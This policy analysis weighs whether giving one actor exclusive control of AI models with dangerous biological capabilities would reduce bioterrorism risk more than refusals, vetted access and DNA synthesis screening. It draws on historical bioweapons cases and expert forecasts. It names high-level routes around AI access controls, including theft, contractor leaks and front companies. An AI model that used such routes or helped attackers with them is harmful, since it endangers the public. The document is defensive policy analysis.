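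Running a model is cheaper than training one, and a terrorist would only need to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI within a year. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models were much cheaper to run than older closed models of similar ability. Both findings concern general or cyber ability, but if biology is similar, someone could run a formerly exclusive capability at home about a year after the best AI gained it, without sending requests to a company that might notice them.

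### Tools that are already public

Even if one actor had a perfect monopoly on general models, many others would still have access to biological design tools. In the survey that Chan and colleagues cite, most of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguard.

University groups and small companies often build these tools from public collections of protein and genome sequences, using much less computing power than a leading language model needs. A rule that allowed only one actor to run huge training projects would not cover most of these tools, and laboratories would still have the copies they already hold.

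Such a monopoly would still withhold the best assistant for operating these tools, which could be a serious obstacle for beginners, though trained biologists can operate the tools themselves. Beginners may also need less help in future because, according to one NTI (2026) interviewee, more companies are offering biological design through ordinary websites. These services keep the model's parameters private, so their owners can at least check customers and withdraw access. NTI adds that limiting access to a model makes it harder for outsiders to know what it can do. A government could therefore struggle to tell which tools were dangerous enough to bring under exclusive control.

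### Is one project harder to rob?

If rivals were somehow held back, theft would become the quickest way to end the monopoly. In a 2024 note on merging western AI developers, Forethought considers whether one project would protect its model better than several. The case for one project is that thieves would have fewer security systems to probe and perhaps fewer models to steal. The project would also have more money for security than any single company, and probably the government's best protection.

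Forethought doubts that this settles the matter. A merged project would be a more tempting target, so it might face more serious attacks before its defences were ready. It could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. A government could instead require strong security from several companies, or provide it to them, without merging them. Forethought concludes that one project's model would be harder to steal but that thieves would be more motivated, and it can't say which effect is larger.

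Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 5% chance a year of having its model's parameters stolen. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is about 23%. A merged project would be safer unless the extra attacks it attracted made theft more than about 4.5 times as likely as at one of those companies. If the same spies could get into all five companies or none, the total risk would be 5% and merging would help much less. Even a single project with a 5% yearly risk has about a 40% chance of having its model stolen within ten years.

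One critic objects that the note compares projects at the same date, by which time a merged project would be more advanced from pooling everyone's resources. A more advanced model is more worth stealing, whoever owns it. The critic would compare projects at the same level of capability, where the incentive to steal is equal and the merged project has better security, and would count any effect on the speed of AI development separately. A co-author of the note tentatively replied that rivals would still have a stronger motive to steal from the merged project, because merging a whole industry would show them how much the country thought was at stake.

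The critic's comparison suits bioweapons better. The danger begins when a model reaches a particular level of ability, and a terrorist who wants that ability doesn't care whether a company or a government owns the model. The author's reply applies mainly to China, and Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. That would help, since most of the people a monopoly is supposed to keep out are weaker thieves. The risk is that a state steals the model and then guards it badly.

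### Leaks through authorised users

Outsiders can also use a restricted model without stealing it, as a private group did with Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a Discord chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that they had been using it since launch. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

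Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the model's parameters, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. A leak of this kind is much less serious than theft of the parameters, and an outsider who gets one answer from an authorised user has only that answer. But a determined attacker might need only a few weeks with the model. The restriction also failed on its first day, which is discouraging because Anthropic had strong reasons to be careful.

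A single holder would have fewer authorised users than Anthropic had. If 500 people could use a model and each had a 0.1% chance a year of letting in an outsider, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year would be 39%. With 50 people, it would be about 5%. The holder would lose much of that advantage if it gave access to vaccine laboratories, DNA companies and allied governments, which all have their own contractors.

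### The order against Claude Fable and Mythos

The US government tried to exclude users on a much larger scale in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every foreign national. Fable 5 had been on general release for only a few days, and Mythos 5 had a more limited release.

Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes the Commerce Secretary's letter of 12 June to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Secretary wrote that Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. He cited laws on exporting civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed controls.

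The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. The company switched off both models for all customers, including American ones, and said it had no other way to comply. Its less capable models stayed available.

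The two sides gave different explanations. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Both accounts concern hacking, and neither side claimed that anyone had used the models for biology.

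Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. SecureBio notes that the department kept the right to reimpose them.

The order shows that a government can cut off a closed model within hours, even one that its developer had released to hundreds of millions of people. That power would be very useful if a model had a dangerous biological capability. Excluding only some users was much harder. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, explains that the rule also covered software that passes requests to the model automatically. A company with a foreign employee could break the rule without anyone opening Claude. Nationality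 is also a poor guide to who would misuse a model, since an American terrorist was as eligible for access under the order as any other American.

For 18 days, Anthropic was almost the only holder of these two models, and its American staff were the only obvious users. But if the company was right that other public models could find the same flaws, others also had that capability. On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. The Chinese model was weaker than Fable 5, but an American export order could not have switched it off.

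SecureBio expects a similar emergency over biology to be harder to handle. Testers can watch a model break into software. Biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, so a model becomes more dangerous gradually, and there may be no single test that shows whether it is too dangerous to release. Officials who gave no reason for a cyber restriction would have even more trouble justifying a biological one. SecureBio therefore wants independent testers to have good access to new models, and shared tests to be in place, before the government has to decide whether to restrict one.

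### What a lasting monopoly would require

To keep a capability for a decade instead of a year, the holder would need control over chips. Such control would be easiest at first, while equivalent models still take a large cluster to train. All three of the cheaper models in the table above exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ computing operations that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023. Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times that amount. If training methods became six times as efficient, a developer could make an equally good model just under the limit, and governments would have to lower it.

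Lowering the limit would eventually bring ordinary research computers under control. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes licences and inspections for advanced AI chips, which few companies make. These would not cover the graphics cards that people already own, which may be enough to run a model as good as last year's. A permanent monopoly would therefore require stopping people from running forbidden models at home, through either restrictions built into nearly all powerful chips or the kind of surveillance Bostrom described.

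Rival states would also have to accept the arrangement. Forethought expects that if the United States merged its AI projects, China would probably speed up its own and try harder to steal the American model. A treaty could prevent this, but China would have to give up a capability that its companies may be only months from having. China might more readily agree to stop those companies from publishing dangerous models, because terrorists with such models would threaten China as well. Two or more states would then each keep the capability from the public, which could prevent many of the same attacks without giving one actor a monopoly.

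Published research may be the hardest to control. Developers catch up partly by reading how others trained their models, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. The holder's government would have to keep new training methods secret, persuade other governments to do the same, and limit the publication of biological data that could make a general model dangerous. Even then, the new technique Toner worries about could end the monopoly by making already-downloaded models more dangerous, without anyone building a new model or stealing the holder's.

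## Who has built and used biological weapons: states, insiders and outsiders

Keeping a dangerous capability with one actor for long would take extraordinary measures, which make sense only if they would stop the people most likely to attack. The evidence about such people comes almost entirely from cases that predate modern AI. The best historical argument for exclusive control is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that tried to kill huge numbers of people and failed. The Soviet weapons programme and the 2001 anthrax letters are much harder to cite in its favour, because the Soviet danger came from people whom a government had trusted with deadly pathogens, and the letters very probably did too.

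### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could prevent. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should start it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the last change to the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

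The cult had far more money and training than most terrorists. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that it was worth between $500 million and $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993, the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were two deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves.

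Aum did more harm with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Asahara concluded from the group's biological failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

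Others attribute the failures to a lack of knowledge, a lack of practical skill, or bad organisation. On knowledge, Bleek thinks the cult most probably never had a dangerous form of either agent, partly because it feared that buying one from a legitimate supplier would leave a trail. Sandbrink adds that the cult's lead scientist may have misunderstood something basic about one of the agents. When Sandbrink tried ChatGPT in June 2023, it could readily explain the point.

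Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, puts more weight on skill. He led the most detailed study of the programme, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with senior members, some on death row. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the think tank CNAS, reports his view that working with bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas chemistry is more a matter of following instructions. The cult's virologist had years of scientific training but little experience with bacteria, so he lacked the right tacit knowledge.

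Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also blames the cult's "paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere", which was bad for scientific judgement. Cult members looked into machines for causing earthquakes. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that management and working conditions affect state programmes too, and that secrecy hinders them further by limiting what colleagues can tell one another.

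AI could remedy these problems to very different degrees. It could supply most of the missing knowledge. It might supply some of the skill, though trials with novices have so far given mixed results. It could also make organisation easier by reducing the number of people who have to work together in secret. Sandbrink says the difficulty of doing so limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. But AI would not have given Asahara better judgement. The cult released one of its agents even though tests on mice had shown no effect, so he already had good evidence, without AI, that the programme was failing.

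Bleek concludes that if Aum had overcome the problem that stopped it, another would probably have stopped it instead. Suppose there were four such problems, each with an independent 80% chance of defeating the cult. Its chance of success would have been 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If AI had reduced two of those 80% chances to 20%, the cult's chance of success would have risen to about 2.6%, sixteen times as high. AI could therefore have made Aum much more dangerous, even though the cult would probably still have failed.

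The police also had several chances to stop the cult. In 1990, they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know about. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling near one of the cult's buildings. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. An earlier test might have ended the programme without any restriction on knowledge or equipment.

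Exclusive control of AI would still have been a safer policy than vetted access against a group like Aum, because Aum had the money and the trained people to set up a plausible research company and apply for an account.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people developed anthrax, five of whom died, and another 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed for more than three years.

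The FBI and the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, carried out the attacks alone. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the case against him. Investigators had earlier focused on Steven Hatfill, another scientist from the same laboratory, but later cleared him.

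The case relied partly on new genetic tests comparing the spores in the letters with those in a flask Ivins looked after. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the results were consistent with the flask being the original source but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. The council also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker needed.

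These findings limit what the science can prove, but they don't clear Ivins. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) states that the committee neither considered his guilt nor reviewed classified material. The Justice Department replied that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation, including much ordinary police evidence that the committee had not examined.

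Even if Ivins was not responsible, there is good reason to suspect an insider. The letters contained a strain that scientists isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and later shared among laboratories around the world. The Justice Department says that nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of that strain, so the spores very probably came from a laboratory. The main unresolved question concerns an overseas site that investigators linked to a terrorist group's alleged anthrax programme. Some samples contained traces of the strain's DNA, but the results were inconsistent and nobody grew live bacteria from them. The National Research Council wanted a more thorough review of that evidence.

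If Ivins was the attacker, restricting AI to one actor would not have stopped him, because he already had the pathogen, the equipment and the skill. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* quotes the official finding that he was among the few American anthrax researchers able to make spores as pure as those in the letters. Exclusive control could still hinder an insider who wanted to work with an unfamiliar pathogen, unless the insider worked for the actor that controlled the AI.

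His supposed motive is another reason to worry about a single holder. The Justice Department argued in its summary that his life's work on the vaccine seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. A frightening attack could have rescued it. An exclusive holder would also employ people whose budgets and careers depended on others taking biological threats seriously, and one of them might decide to demonstrate the threat. However, the attacker does not seem to have been trying to kill as many people as possible. Two of the letters told the recipient to take penicillin, and the other two said they contained anthrax.

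The laboratory's checks on its staff missed serious warning signs. Gustavson's *Risky Business* summarises a lecture in which the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten said that Ivins had answered mental health questions on clearance forms with question marks. Nobody followed these up. His therapists sent letters that should have caused concern, but nobody read them because they were long and hard to decipher. A colleague told investigators that Ivins could not have done it.

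Nuclear security experts have found the same weakness in places with much tighter controls. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Good guards may have deterred outsiders from trying, so this record doesn't show that guarding nuclear material is useless, but it does mean that a holder should expect its own staff to be the most likely source of a leak.

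Culp argues in *Lessons not learned* that microbiologists should face the same scrutiny as people who work with nuclear weapons, although expert panels have rejected intrusive monitoring of those who do unclassified research. Monitoring all microbiologists so closely would be expensive and would probably drive many away. A single holder of dangerous AI capabilities could apply such rules to the few hundred people with access. It could also require two people for sensitive work, whereas Ivins often worked alone at night. This closer oversight is an advantage of giving few people access, as long as someone outside the holder enforces the rules.

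### State programmes

States have spent much more on biological weapons than any terrorist group. Righetti collects estimates that allow a rough comparison, although only the figure for Aum clearly includes an adjustment for inflation:

| Programme | Estimated spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | $35 billion | Several diseases developed into weapons |
| United States | $700 million | A small arsenal, which the country gave up after 1969 |
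| Iraq | $80 million | Weapons that it never used |
| Aum Shinrikyo (all weapons of mass destruction) | $60 million | No known victims of its biological attacks |
| South Africa | $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |

Money alone doesn't produce an effective weapon. Even the Soviet programme's work on engineered pathogens, its main focus for two decades, seems never to have got past an exploratory stage. AI design tools could help most with this kind of work, although a state with billions to spend could probably get its own model.

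The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after agreeing to ban such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but gives countries no right to inspect each other's programmes. The Soviet government was a depositary of the treaty, along with the American and British governments. It then set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, as cover for much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

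In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the facility, but outsiders could not prove it until after President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

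The Sverdlovsk cover-up is more relevant than the accident itself to whether one actor should hold a dangerous AI capability. The accident was not misuse, and a stolen or faulty AI model cannot infect a city by itself. But the Soviet Union hid a huge programme for about twenty years while publicly supporting the treaty that banned it. If one state had exclusive use of a dangerous biological capability, other countries would need much better evidence than its promises to use it only for defence. They would need inspectors with a right of entry and enough expertise to understand what they saw.

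States are also the only actors known to have killed large numbers of people with biological weapons. Imperial Japan used them against China in the 1930s and 1940s, killing an estimated thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. The highest estimates exceed the 100,000-death threshold for catastrophic misuse, though over many attacks rather than one. Righetti also mentions Rhodesia, whose chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. In both cases the victims had no similar weapon to retaliate with, and the rivals of an actor with exclusive access to dangerous AI capabilities would be in much the same position.

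Other states held back for practical reasons. According to Sandbrink, the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq probably feared retaliation and doubted that its weapons would work. More reliable weapons, which AI might make possible, would weaken that restraint.

### Smallpox under guard

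Smallpox comes closest to a real test of restricting a biological danger to very few holders. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, but dozens of laboratories had kept samples of the virus in the years before. In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox from virus kept in a laboratory in her building. She died the following month, and her mother caught it too but survived.

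Parker's death gave new urgency to the World Health Organization's effort to reduce the number of laboratories with the virus. By 1984, only two authorised repositories remained, in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its stock to Siberia. The WHO inspects both sites. Its member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the remaining virus, partly because some scientists want it for research on vaccines and treatments.

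This arrangement seems to have worked very well against accidents. Laboratory-linked smallpox outbreaks occurred in London in 1973 and in Birmingham in 1978, but the world has had no known case since. Better laboratory safety is part of the reason, but inspectors can also watch two laboratories far more closely than dozens. Most countries accepted the arrangement without having a stock of their own.

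The arrangement was much less successful at preventing a holder from making weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, says the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon. Outsiders have not confirmed all of his claims, but if this one is right, one of the two governments trusted with the virus was preparing to use it in war.

Other samples were also missing from the count. In July 2014, workers clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six vials labelled as smallpox that dated from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. The vials had sat in an ordinary storage room throughout the thirty years when only two repositories, one of them in the United States, were supposed to hold the virus. The WHO had relied on governments and laboratories to report what they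 had, so it could not learn of samples they had forgotten. Model parameters would be even harder to account for, because anyone with access can copy them without removing the original.

In 2018, a Canadian team working towards a safer vaccine reported that it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, without a sample of the virus. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but the work made it much more plausible that someone could one day recreate smallpox, even if all existing samples were secure. Protection now also depends on screening DNA orders and on WHO rules that limit how much of the smallpox genome other laboratories may have.

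A rival that trains its own model without stealing anything poses the same problem for an AI holder that the horsepox work posed for the smallpox repositories. The repositories had more than thirty years before that problem arose, whereas open-weight AI models have stayed within a year of the frontier. Exclusive custody was also easier for smallpox because almost nobody needed the virus, while thousands of laboratories have a legitimate use for a model that is good at biology.

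### Motive without ability

After Aum and the anthrax letters, many experts expected much worse attacks. Righetti describes a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, from the University of Maryland, reports that several prominent people predicted mass casualties from such terrorism within five or ten years. No biological attack has caused mass casualties in the quarter-century since the letters.

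Nobody is known to have killed 100,000 people in a biological attack in the 80 years since the Second World War. That record is a good reason to be sceptical of alarming predictions, but it can't show that the risk is low enough to ignore. If the risk of such an attack had been a constant 5% a year, the chance of 80 years without one would be less than 2%. At 1% a year, it would be about 45%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a 5% annual risk but very weak evidence against a 1% risk, which would still be alarming. It is also weak evidence about a future in which AI changes what attackers can do.

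Cases of terrorism are even rarer. Bleek counts only two known attempts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the 2001 letters. Even if each serious attempt by a group like Aum had a 30% chance of killing many people, a single attempt would still most likely fail. Attempts may be rare because the work is difficult, since a group that expects to fail will usually choose guns or explosives, and AI could change that expectation.

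So far, the actors best able to kill on a huge scale with a disease have mostly had strong reasons not to. States feared retaliation and harm to their own people. Ivins, if he was responsible, had the skill to do more damage than he did. Asahara wanted the apocalypse and expected his followers to survive it, so retaliation would hardly have deterred him, but he had no working biological weapon. Righetti focuses on individuals and very small groups because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI has the most room to increase what they can do.

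This is a fairly strong historical case for restricting access, and it applies to outsiders who share Asahara's aims and whose main obstacles AI can remove. The anthrax letters and the Soviet programme give no comparable reason to expect that restricting dangerous AI capabilities to one actor would protect people, because trusted scientists and governments already had what they needed.

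## One holder against layered safeguards: a comparison in numbers

Refusals, vetted access and synthesis screening would stop largely the same outsiders that exclusive control would keep away from AI. A single holder is therefore worth having only if it removes more risk than those safeguards do. Nobody has measured whether it would, but forecasters have estimated how much risk AI might add and how much safeguards might remove. We can use their estimates to calculate how trustworthy and how leakproof a single holder would have to be.

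### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The most useful forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters. TIME dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI. The experts' median answers were:

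| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the layered safeguards, governments would require leading models to be closed, and developers would protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to drop its refusals. The major economies would also make synthesis screening mandatory. The 0.4% is a forecast for the model safeguards and screening together, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

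The survey had no question about a single holder. The closest policy it covered was a rule that leading models must be closed, which would still let any number of companies sell access to them.

The forecasts probably count accidents as well as attacks. The 2025 study uses the term "human-caused", as does the institute's later survey by Parry and colleagues, which counted both. Part of the 0.3% may therefore be the risk of accidents. AI probably adds mostly to the risk of attacks, though amateurs trying to make influenza could also release it by mistake.

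TIME's headline on the study said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. This was because the experts' forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test, and OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Most participants had not expected that until after 2030. But Parry and colleagues began their survey no earlier than August 2025, months after o3's result, and their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two samples differed, and the later question was slightly broader. Even so, if passing the test had multiplied the risk by five, the later forecasters should have given a much higher figure. The influenza scenario is a better basis for comparing policies because it concerns what people can do with a model rather than how the model scores.

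Answers also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, the middle half of first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results gave a median of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they learned those results.

Forecasts from different groups of experts can be hard to reconcile. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts from an earlier tournament about a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. The experts' median forecast was 1.22% by 2030 and 8% by 2050, an average increase of about 0.34 percentage points a year between those dates. That is about the same yearly risk that experts in the 2025 study gave for a disaster 800 times smaller. The superforecasters in the tournament gave 0.25% and 1.5%, or about 0.06 points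 a year. Because the forecasts differ so much, they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when an attack will happen.

### Where the added risk comes from

Righetti, who studies security risks from AI at the research organisation GovAI, limits his estimate to individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. For each type of person, he multiplies the number of people by the share who could make the virus, the share who would get past the authorities and other obstacles, and the rate at which capable people would try. He then multiplies the result by a 20% chance that the virus would kill at least 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold for catastrophic misuse.

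His main AI scenario assumes that nobody adds new safeguards, and it has two conditions. A trial would have to find that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus. An expert panel would also have to rate the attack plans that such graduates wrote with AI as satisfactory. The Active Site trial found no effect close to that size with mid-2025 models.

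| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, or 40% with AI | 1%, or 11% with AI | 0.1%, or 1% with AI |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |
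| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.12%, or 0.24% with AI | 0.03%, or 0.69% with AI | 0.01%, or 0.21% with AI |

The bottom row multiplies Righetti's central values. His tables label the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his totals roughly match only if it is the share who get through. The groups add up to about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. His simulations, which draw each value from a range, give 0.15% and 1.0%.

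By these numbers, people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, but only about an eighth of the increase that AI causes. Most of the increase comes from science graduates, because there are so many of them and few can make a virus today.

This limits how much a single holder could add to good vetting. If companies vetted their customers so well that only people with biology doctorates could get dangerous help, AI would add about 0.12 percentage points of risk instead of nearly a full point. Restricting the capabilities to a single holder would shut out those biologists too, but could remove at most that 0.12 points. With real vetting, the figure could be higher because some impostors would get through, or lower because many of the 150,000 biologists would be turned away.

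Righetti's least certain input is how often capable people would try. He found about two comparable cases in thirty years, which suggests 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1, and he chose a figure in between. Police may have foiled plots they never made public. If every group tried ten times as often, the risk would be about ten times as high, which helps explain why his 90% range for the AI scenario is as wide as 0.15% to 13%.

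According to Righetti's summary on GovAI's website, he concluded that AI might raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the full report, those are the median estimates of the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work, and his own are 0.15% and 1.0%. The website also gives a different figure for the economic damage, so it may describe an earlier draft. The full report is the better source because it shows the calculation and separates the two sets of estimates.

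The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks, because he showed them his reasoning before they gave their own numbers. The similarity between his increase of 0.85 points and the 0.95 in the institute's influenza scenario is also weaker support, because that scenario assumes a far larger effect, with half of all non-experts able to make the virus. If half of the science graduates in his model could make it, the model's central values would give a yearly risk of about 3.6%, nearly three times the institute's 1.25%. His lower death threshold explains some of the gap, but probably not all.

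### How safe the holder would have to be

The institute's medians allow a rough comparison, though it is only an illustration that no forecaster has endorsed. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk (1.25 minus 0.3). The safeguards remove 0.85 points of that increase, leaving 0.10.

A single holder would leave two kinds of risk. Let h be the yearly risk, in percentage points, that the holder or its staff will use the capability for a catastrophic attack. Let L be the share of the time that the capability is loose, meaning that outsiders have it and no safeguards stand in their way. The single holder then does better than the safeguards only if

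h + 0.95L < 0.10

If L is 5%, or six months in a decade, the second term is 0.0475, so h must stay below about 0.05. The table shows the highest h at which a single holder does as well as the safeguards. The last column shows the result if the safeguards work only half as well as the forecasters expected, removing 0.425 points and leaving 0.525.

| Share of time the capability is loose | Highest h if safeguards work as forecast | Highest h if they work half as well |
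|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.43 |
| 25% | The holder always does worse | 0.29 |
| 50% | The holder always does worse | 0.05 |

An h of 0.05 is a chance of one in 2,000 a year. The hypothetical holder with 100 employees would carry about twenty times that risk if each employee could act alone, but a tenth of it if any use required two of them. Internal controls could therefore determine whether a single holder is safer than the alternative.

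No track record could confirm that a holder was below the limit, because it would take about 6,000 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was under one in 2,000. The Soviet programme and the anthrax letters are good reasons not to assume that h is zero, but they don't show whether it is 0.01 or 0.1, and that difference is enough to change the answer.

The limit on L may be even harder to meet, because open-weight models have stayed within a year of the frontier. If a holder kept its lead for one year and outsiders then had the capability without safeguards for nine, L would be 90%. The leaks alone would then add 0.855 points, which is a worse result than if safeguards worked half as well as forecast.

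### What would reverse the answer

If h is 0.2 and L is 5%, a single holder leaves about 0.25 points of added risk. Safeguards would leave about 0.1 points if they worked as forecast, but more than 0.5 points if they worked half as well. A government that doubts its safeguards could therefore reasonably accept a holder that would otherwise be too dangerous.

The 2026 poll of 272 experts gives some reason to doubt them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030 at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk, and at more than 20% without. On those figures, the efforts would remove over 40% of the risk, whereas the institute's experts expected safeguards to remove almost 90% of the risk AI adds. The poll covered every kind of weapon and counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, so neither its probabilities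 nor its risk-reduction measures match the institute's. Still, it makes the last column of the table look like a realistic possibility.

The 0.10 is also fragile because it is a small difference between two rounded forecasts, and few people can reliably tell a 0.35% risk from a 0.5% one. If the experts' median with safeguards had been 0.35% instead of 0.4%, only 0.05 points would remain, and with L at 5%, h would have to be almost zero. If the median had been 0.5%, 0.20 points would remain and h could be as high as 0.15.

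Subtracting one median from another adds a further error. Three forecasters might expect AI to raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, from 0.3% to 1.25%, and from 1% to 1.3%. The median forecast would then rise by 0.95 points, from 0.3% to 1.25%, but the median of their individual increases would be only 0.3 points. The institute's figure of 0.95 points could be too high or too low for the same reason.

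The formula is also biased against the single holder. It adds risk to the holder's total for every month that outsiders have the capability, while the estimate for safeguards is for a world in which all leading models are closed. Keeping them closed would take much the same control over publication and theft that a monopoly needs, including China's cooperation. The experts may have allowed for some failures when they answered 0.4%, but nobody can tell how many.

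Suppose instead that both arrangements lose control for the same share of the time, L, and that AI adds the full 0.95 points whenever they do. With safeguards, AI then adds 0.10(1 − L) + 0.95L. The 0.95L term is the same for both arrangements and cancels out, so the single holder does better if h is below 0.10(1 − L). That limit is 0.095 when L is 5%, and 0.05 when L is 50%, a level at which the original formula ruled out the single holder. The single holder compares better still if several companies would lose control more often than one, and worse if a monopoly would push rivals to build or steal the capability sooner.

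So a single holder that leaks is not necessarily worse than safeguards, because the same leaks could defeat both. If they do, only measures that don't depend on controlling the model still protect people.

### A single holder with safeguards as well

Synthesis screening still works after a model escapes. A government that chose a single holder would have no reason to give up screening, so a fairer comparison would include it on both sides.

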